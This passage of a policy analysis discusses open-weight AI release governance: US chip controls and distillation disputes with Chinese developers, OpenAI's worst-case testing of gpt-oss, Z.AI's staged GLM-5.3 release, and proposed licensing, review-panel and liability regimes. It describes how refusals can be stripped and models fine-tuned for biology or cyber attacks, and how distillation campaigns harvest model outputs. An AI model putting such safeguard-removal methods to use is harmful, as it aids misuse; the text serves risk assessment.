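The evidence about Moonshot also comes from unnamed people. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and one person said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the 750-chip threshold also applies.

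Analysts speaking on the record find such delays plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing mainly affect the long first stage of training a new flagship model. Safeguards against distillation have a quicker effect, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model after that stage. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, so the rule may hurt Z.AI less than the forecast for GLM-5.5 suggests.

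DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but he thinks switching to Chinese chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to US controls.

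Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, the number of chips a developer has will become a less reliable guide to what it can build.

### Distillation

American companies that host closed models can act against distillation themselves by identifying customers who collect the models' answers in bulk and closing those customers' accounts. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

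Blocking accounts does not stop every distillation campaign. Foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil. Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark in October, so a developer can now run that model on its own servers and collect its answers without Meta seeing.

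Congress has considered penalties, and in July the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two criticisms of the bill. Critics say it relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which the company writes and can change at any time. The bill would also create a public list of distillers, and critics fear that officials would accept companies' accusations without checking them. They want protection for open-source work and safety research, because distillation is also a standard research method.

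In October, two members of the House introduced a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, work with industry on voluntary ways to detect and prevent distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Better protection against distillation would not affect equally dangerous models trained without distillation. Stout considers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" a trade argument. A Chinese developer could address the IP complaint by buying a licence from Anthropic, but that would not make the published weights any safer.

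### The American debate over Chinese models

US officials considered restricting Chinese open models before K3 appeared. In 2025, the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, describes three other ideas from that period: an official security warning, supply-chain rules against Chinese models, and an order making American hosts legally responsible for the models' security problems. The administration dropped these plans because some officials feared that regulation would slow American innovation.

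In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot introduced K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were trying to revive the plans. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so this was the last week in which anyone could have prevented the release. The White House made its distillation charge and Bessent threatened sanctions on 22 July, but Moonshot published the weights five days later.

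The administration then moved towards narrower measures. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, said the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter against them and Anthropic's chief executive denied that the company had ever sought a ban.

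Administration officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-model developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. By August, after protests from technology companies, they had decided instead to focus on making American models more competitive. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration's voluntary framework for frontier models, which excludes open ones, "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

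The restrictions that followed in November concerned chips. On 23 November, a week after releasing the remote-access rule, Commerce put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex on the Entity List because of the risk that it would divert advanced chips, not for publishing a model. According to an unnamed person cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

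Adding a developer to the Entity List probably wouldn't keep its models out of the United States, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, not what they may download from it. Commerce listed Z.AI in January 2025. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, the company released the open model GLM-4.5 about six months later. Despite the listing, Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after suffering a break-in.

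### Platforms, hosts and customers

The US government could order Hugging Face to remove a model that a foreign developer has published. Removal would make the model harder to find, but foreign platforms could keep offering it. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that a complete ban would be almost impossible to enforce, because companies can keep downloaded weights on their own machines.

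A platform would also have to decide which models counted as Chinese. Americans have presumably made many of the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A ban that covered derivatives would remove work by American researchers and companies, but one that exempted them would let someone publish a lightly altered copy of a banned model under another name. Some American models have a less direct connection to China. For example, the American developer Thinking Machines reportedly trained its Inkling model partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models.

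The government could have more effect on the hosting companies that most users of the largest models depend on, though much would depend on the model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to get Moonshot's agreement, so sanctions that barred dealings with Moonshot could stop big American cloud companies from offering it lawfully. GLM-5.2's licence lets a host offer the model without any contact with Z.AI, so the government would need a rule against the model itself.

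A court might strike down such a rule. The main US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Courts have not settled whether it covers model weights.

Making hosts legally responsible would be less drastic than a ban, but it would favour companies that can afford lawyers and insurance. Customers could also avoid an American host's checks by moving to hosts abroad or running the model privately.

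Officials have more freedom over what the government buys, and in the summer they discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. Agencies that stopped using Chinese models would no longer risk sending data to a Chinese host or relying on a model with a hidden flaw. They might have to pay more, and testers at CAISI would still need to examine the models. But even the Pentagon's dealings with suppliers can be challenged in court. In October, a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions that followed when the Pentagon listed Alibaba as a company that helps the Chinese military, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

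A ban on private use would be the hardest to enforce and would mostly affect people who obey the law. Someone planning a cyberattack would have little reason to comply, and nobody could see what that person ran on a private machine. Start-ups would lose access to cheap models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides* describes a letter in which 179 start-ups told the administration that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". These start-ups have a financial interest in low prices, but their customers also benefit from them.

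### Slowing training and preventing publication

Chip controls can delay training a model, but they have little effect on a finished one. Moonshot needed a lot of computing power to train K3 and very little to upload it. By the time outsiders can test a model and show that it is dangerous, the developer no longer needs the chips to release it.

Delaying open releases can still give defenders more time. If every strong open release came six months later and closed models kept their present pace, open models, which have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, would trail by ten to thirteen. Defenders would gain less time if a developer outside the controls published an equally capable model first. The November rule doesn't limit what Meta or Mistral can rent, and either could publish a model that Moonshot could no longer train.

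The rule also poorly fits the risk of open release because it applies to companies based on where they are headquartered. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese developer faces the same limit whether it plans to publish its weights or keep them private.

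The rule might even encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. It covers computing power they rent to serve customers as well as to train models, so a developer short of chips has another reason to publish and let foreign hosts run the model.

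## What release rules can developers set for themselves?

Chip controls can slow a Chinese developer, but the developer still decides what to do with a finished model. Most developers in other countries have the same freedom, and some have written rules for when they would keep weights private.

Many of these rules are part of frontier safety policies, which became common among AI companies after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes such a policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability, the company takes precautions it chose beforehand, such as limiting access to verified users or not releasing the model at all.

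### How a release rule works

To set a release rule, a developer needs a capability threshold, a test of whether the model reaches it, and a decision that follows from the result. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The right test depends on the kind of release. A developer that hosts a model can test the service as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring switched on. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to estimate the most that other people could do with the model, because they can remove its refusals and train it further. In a worst-case test, the developer makes such changes itself and measures the modified model's capabilities.

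The threshold also has to be lower for open weights. Suppose a company will accept 10 units of expected harm from a model, and its filters, monitoring and account bans prevent 90% of misuse. It can host a model that would cause 100 units of harm without these measures, but it can publish the weights only if the unprotected model would cause 10 units or less, counting any abilities that other people could add. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent as a hosted product even though it treated the model as having High capability in biology. OpenAI could not have kept the same safeguards on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues note that the difference between hosted and open models is smaller if customers can use a hosted model's fine-tuning service to override its safeguards.

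Testing can also leave a developer in doubt. In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could withdraw the model later, an option that a developer with the same doubt would lose by publishing the weights.

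### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it would test the models under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and then postponed the release, citing safety concerns. It published the weights on 5 August.

Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the published version. The OpenAI team made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b and kept them private. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

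One version complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. Others also had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. The table compares the biology version with human experts, using baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Human score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Higher |
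| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Higher |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong expert) | Lower |

The team also compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High. The modified gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on a test of obscure laboratory knowledge but did worse on the company's other biology tests.

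In cybersecurity, the model failed every attack on a simulated network unless it had hints. It gave up too early, misused its tools and ran out of time, and extra cyber training hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

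OpenAI also considered marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the modified gpt-oss-120b scored about three to five points higher on average. During the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. With these included, at least one open model scored close to gpt-oss-120b on most of the tests, and OpenAI concluded that its model would not significantly advance open models' biological capabilities.

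The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss-120b than on its rivals in one respect, because the team did not give the rivals the same harmful training. But it shows how competitors' releases can make a developer's release look safer within a few weeks. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well, so that small increases do not add up unnoticed.

### What the outside reviewers could judge

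OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its testing methods. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it replaced a laboratory-procedures test that had overestimated models' performance, and it explained more clearly what kind of attacker it assumed.

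METR (2025) reports that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it had to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. It could suggest only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and it did not evaluate whether the company should publish the weights.

METR also asked what score would have led OpenAI to rate the model High. OpenAI replied that it makes such judgements through "a holistic process". It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The undisclosed thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests. METR thought the remaining test, which has only 108 questions on published laboratory procedures, could be especially important to the classification.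 Outsiders know that the modified gpt-oss-120b did badly on that test, but not what score would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

### Describing the attacker

The result of a worst-case test also depends on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* found that developers often leave these assumptions vague. It proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this description before testing, as medical researchers register the plan for a trial, so that they could not choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

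OpenAI's assumptions cover money and technical skill fairly well, but they leave out a case METR mentions, in which a biology start-up with more resources retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that derivative without paying for the training. A developer using the taxonomy might still miss this case, because the taxonomy describes each actor separately and the danger here comes from one actor building on another's work.

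The taxonomy makes tests easier to compare, but a developer needs another rule to decide how much risk is acceptable and when to stage a release.

### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues supply one in the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will use the model. Developers of open weights can't know this in advance.
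- **Threat source:** who might cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the most capable of these groups could make the weights do.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together rather than setting a separate pass mark for each. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

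| Zone | Remaining risk | Release choice |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified copies | Publish the weights with documentation, then watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Stage or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

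The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. A company that hosts a yellow model can keep checking customers' identities and screening their requests, but one that plans to publish the weights can do so only until the upload. It therefore needs a reason to think the model will be green by then. For example, it might have removed a dangerous ability, or defenders might have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit. If the developer changes the model's training or tools in the meantime, Tse and colleagues want it to repeat the affected tests.

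The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than releasing a closed model does, and they would add loss of control to the framework if such evidence appeared. Even if they are right, publication could make the consequences worse, because nobody can shut down every copy of an open model the way a company can shut down a model it hosts.

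### Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI wrote in its model description, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

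Z.AI delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds and gave selected security partners access first. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delayed open release on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's measures as temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models, with no planned end date.

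Z.AI released the weights on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement. The delay gave outsiders a chance to examine the model while Z.AI could still change or withhold it. CAISI finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after that model's weights came out.

Three weeks would not have been enough to repair most of the 2,436 flaws, judging by how slowly people fixed those that Anthropic's partners found. The restrictions on the model's most sensitive abilities also became much less effective once anyone could download it and remove the refusals. Before the evaluation was over, Z.AI announced how long the delay would last, which suggests it had already decided to release the model and was preparing to do so, though it could presumably have changed its mind if a partner had found something alarming.

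GLM-5.3 also exposes a weakness in worst-case testing, which can miss gains that better training methods would produce. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from later training, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of turning security flaws into attacks. A well-resourced group could have tried similar training on the GLM-5.2 weights, which were already public. A year earlier, OpenAI found that extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss-120b. That result was probably right for that model and those methods, but another team with better methods may get much more out of the same weights.

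### Openness in tiers

Tse and colleagues mostly leave the judgement to the developer. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want developers to publish powerful models only when credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks. They want government AI safety institutes to lead work on thresholds and tests. The developer might present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model's safety to the tests that support them.

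Under this proposal, most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. Medical researchers already get sensitive genetic and health records from dbGaP and the UK Biobank this way. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

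Verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan, because a single leak makes the weights public, as it did with the first LLaMA. A sandbox avoids this, but somebody has to pay for the computers and staff, and researchers may not be able to make every change they want.

### Who else publishes worst-case tests?

Few other developers of open-weight models have published anything as detailed as OpenAI's study. The Apertus team took the most similar approach, removing the refusals from its candidate models before testing the help they gave with weapons. Mistral reported a refusal rate for Large 4, but only for the unmodified model. Moonshot reported how much its restrictions lowered K3.1 Pro's cyber score, which is a better measure of capability than a refusal rate but doesn't show how much of that capability an attacker could restore.

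In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Community projects such as EleutherAI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, typically had no formal release rules. Some developers may run worst-case tests but keep the results private, so outsiders cannot check them.

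### What self-imposed rules can achieve

A developer that writes its own release rule also decides whether its model has passed. It may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and promised customers a release date. A holistic judgement lets it weigh evidence that no single score captures, but also makes it easier to justify a release it already wants. The developer can also rewrite the rule later, and some policies already let it weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without similar ones.

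One company's release rule doesn't bind other companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological and other weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had outscored it on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. If it had been, keeping Opus 4 closed would not have kept the capability private.

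Staged release is still worth the short delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is too dangerous to publish, and that partners with early access would discover this half the time. If the developer then withheld the model, early access would prevent half of the dangerous releases. If the partners found nothing, the chance that the model was dangerous would fall from 10% to about 5%. The developer would delay release by only a few weeks, during which it could sell hosted access and defenders could start on repairs.

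Structured access lets developers share a model that fails the test without publishing it, so they don't have to withhold it entirely. Because they can still earn money from the model, they lose less if it fails and have less reason to convince themselves that it passed.

These benefits depend on the developer being willing to act on a bad result. METR suggests publishing fixed thresholds in advance, or at least showing them to outside reviewers before each evaluation. The developer would still make the decision, but others could tell whether it had followed its own rule.

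## Who else could have a say before a release?

Regulators, outside reviewers, courts and even rival companies could share the decision to release a model's weights, which developers now mostly make alone. The effect would depend largely on how many of them had to agree.

### One vote, a majority or a veto

Suppose five judges each estimate what a release is worth to the world. As in the model of the unilateralist's curse, their errors are independent and standard normal, and each judge votes for release if their own estimate is above zero.

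| Votes needed for release | Chance of release if harmful (V* = −1) | Chance of release if beneficial (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may publish) | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (anyone may refuse) | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote is right about 97% of the time, whether the model is harmful or beneficial, compared with 84% for a single judge deciding alone. If any judge can publish, 58% of harmful models are released. Giving every judge a veto leads to the opposite error just as often, withholding 58% of beneficial models.

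The two mistakes may not be equally harmful, though. A wrongful refusal often does less harm because it can be reversed. If harmful and beneficial models are equally common, requiring four votes is better than a simple majority once a wrongful release does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Unanimity is better than four votes only if a wrongful release does about 150 times as much harm. A possible pandemic might justify requiring unanimity, but a slight increase in online fraud would not.

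### Licences and emergency orders

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an agency's approval before it publishes. Suppose any of five developers could publish a capability, but one regulator, who is as likely to misjudge it as each developer is, has to approve it first. The chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 9%, and a beneficial one still comes out 84% of the time. A single regulator's veto blocks far fewer beneficial releases than five separate vetoes would.

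The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, comes closest to this. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced and have complete access to developers' systems and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. If developers needed a permit for training, the government would learn about a model before any weights existed. But officials with so much discretion could favour some companies over others, and the *Bernstein* panel objected to similar discretion in licensing encryption software.

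Other proposals would let developers publish unless the government objects. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would also make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

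Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another bill that would require leading companies to build ways to shut down or slow their models.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new department, by refusing a permit | The department's definition of "advanced" AI |
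| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to a challenge in federal court | A model judged unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A model judged too dangerous |

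A company cannot build a shutdown switch for copies it doesn't control. If the AI Kill Switch Act covered open weights, it would either ban their release or require something impossible.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Wilful violations would be crimes, and the penalty could reach $10 million per violation per day, so defying an order for 90 days might cost $900 million.

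The bill's requirement of "imminent" risk suits hosted models better than open weights. The government can wait until a hosted model is close to causing a disaster and then have it switched off. With open weights, its last chance to act is before the upload, which may come months before anyone fine-tunes the model for an attack. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a government lawyer could argue that the upload itself creates one, even if the disaster would come later, though a judge might disagree. The government would also have to justify its order again every 90 days, and a single lapse would let the developer publish the weights permanently.

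The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter on marginal risk than some companies' own policies. It excludes harm from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the bill covers. A developer therefore could not easily excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's open model gives them too. This would help prevent each release from raising the baseline for the next.

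The Act also treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report on the model's capabilities and risks. A company that had offered a model through an API could not rely on its old report when it published the weights. But it could publish the new report on the day of the upload, which would give officials no time to act. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the current voluntary federal review gives officials 30 days of early access to closed models. The same period for open models would be longer than Moonshot, Mistral or Z.AI held back the weights of its main 2026 release.

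### Who falls outside the bills

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb it would pass that threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as much text as the first version of Apertus used. K3 may therefore fall outside the Act unless its later training took a great deal of computing. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

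Only "very large" developers would need continuous outside checks. These are companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The thresholds spare universities and start-ups a heavy burden, but a start-up like Moonshot can publish near-frontier weights with revenue far below the threshold.

The Act might cover someone who alters a large open model at home, because it counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes. Even if it did, an anonymous uploader would be unlikely to file a report. The Act would require large developers to secure their weights and report thefts, which might prevent some leaks but could not reverse one.

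Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to stop. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order that a developer can then challenge, whereas Anthropic wants the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. If Commerce and the judge each err as often as the judges in the table, they would fail to stop 29% of the harmful releases that reach them but wrongly stop only 2.5% of the beneficial ones, compared with 16% of each for one official acting alone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other department could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that protection, because an order took Fable and Mythos offline in June.

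A company that helps write such a bill may shape it to suit itself. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Their concern is reasonable, because closed developers would gain if their open rivals faced more scrutiny. But companies with an interest in open weights can influence rules too, as Nvidia and its allies apparently did with the voluntary federal review.

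Clear standards and quick decisions make capture harder and would also help a licensing law survive in court. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The FRONTIER Act already has several. The Secretary would have to give reasons for an order, set conditions for lifting it, and bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

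The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majority may be more willing to regulate AI, but President Trump has rejected calls for more oversight and could veto what it passes.

### Independent review panels

A government could also leave the judgement to specialists. There is a precedent in biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat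 the work.

The journals held back the papers while the board, the researchers and the World Health Organization discussed them. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June, but Fouchier's would have stayed unpublished if the board's support had needed to be unanimous.

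The board had no power to forbid publication, so it depended on the journals to cooperate. It also got involved late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference and reviewers had copies of the papers. Officials hoped to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, but never set up a workable system. AI developers have less trouble with this because they can offer structured access.

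The horsepox paper shows another weakness, which is that an author can keep trying new journals until one accepts. Other journals rejected the paper, possibly for scientific rather than security reasons, before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 with the approval of its own committee on research open to misuse. If a developer could show a harmful model to five panels in turn and release it once any of them approved, the chance of release would be back at 58%.

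The FRONTIER Act would create something like a review panel for very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to assess its safety measures continuously. The verifier would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who would decide whether to issue an order.

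A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives it a reason to be cautious, but it also has a reason to be lenient because the developer chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous.

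Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that any such payment creates a conflict of interest. The government could instead tax all large developers to fund the reviews and assign an evaluator to each model. Developers could then no longer choose their own evaluators, though evaluators might still hope to work for a developer later.

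A panel of only technical experts would leave out most of the people a release affects. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Two of the features she found were clear limits on who may use the resource and a say for most users in changing the rules. A panel could give more people a say by including university researchers, security staff and people harmed by earlier releases. Limits on use are harder to copy, because nobody can control who uses weights after publication, so a community could manage access to a model this way only while its weights stayed private.

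Panels can only reach individuals through a platform or another intermediary. Hugging Face could refuse to host certain models unless a panel had approved them, just as a journal can reject a paper. Someone could avoid the panel by sharing the files as a torrent, as a scientist can by posting a paper online.

### Liability for what others do

Liability leaves the decision to release with the developer alone, but the developer knows that a court may make it pay if somebody uses its model or a derivative to cause harm. In the earlier formula, liability raises *s*, the share of the harm that the publisher bears.

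Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million from publishing a model that has a 1% chance of enabling an attack costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep the weights private. But a company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million, which is less than it expects to gain by publishing. Compulsory insurance could solve this, because an insurer would charge at least $500 million for full cover. But insurers probably wouldn't offer $50 billion of cover against such an unfamiliar risk.

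Full liability can also discourage releases that would do more good than harm. In the earlier example of a release that left the world 11 units better off, a publisher liable for all 50 units of harm would lose 49 and keep the model private. A negligence rule avoids some of this. The publisher pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, so it can publish a useful model after thorough testing. The Senate draft's duty of care might work this way, depending on the final text and who can sue.

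Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care when strangers can remove every safeguard. Victims would also need to show which model the attacker used and that the attack would probably have failed without it. Courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for someone else's deliberate crime.

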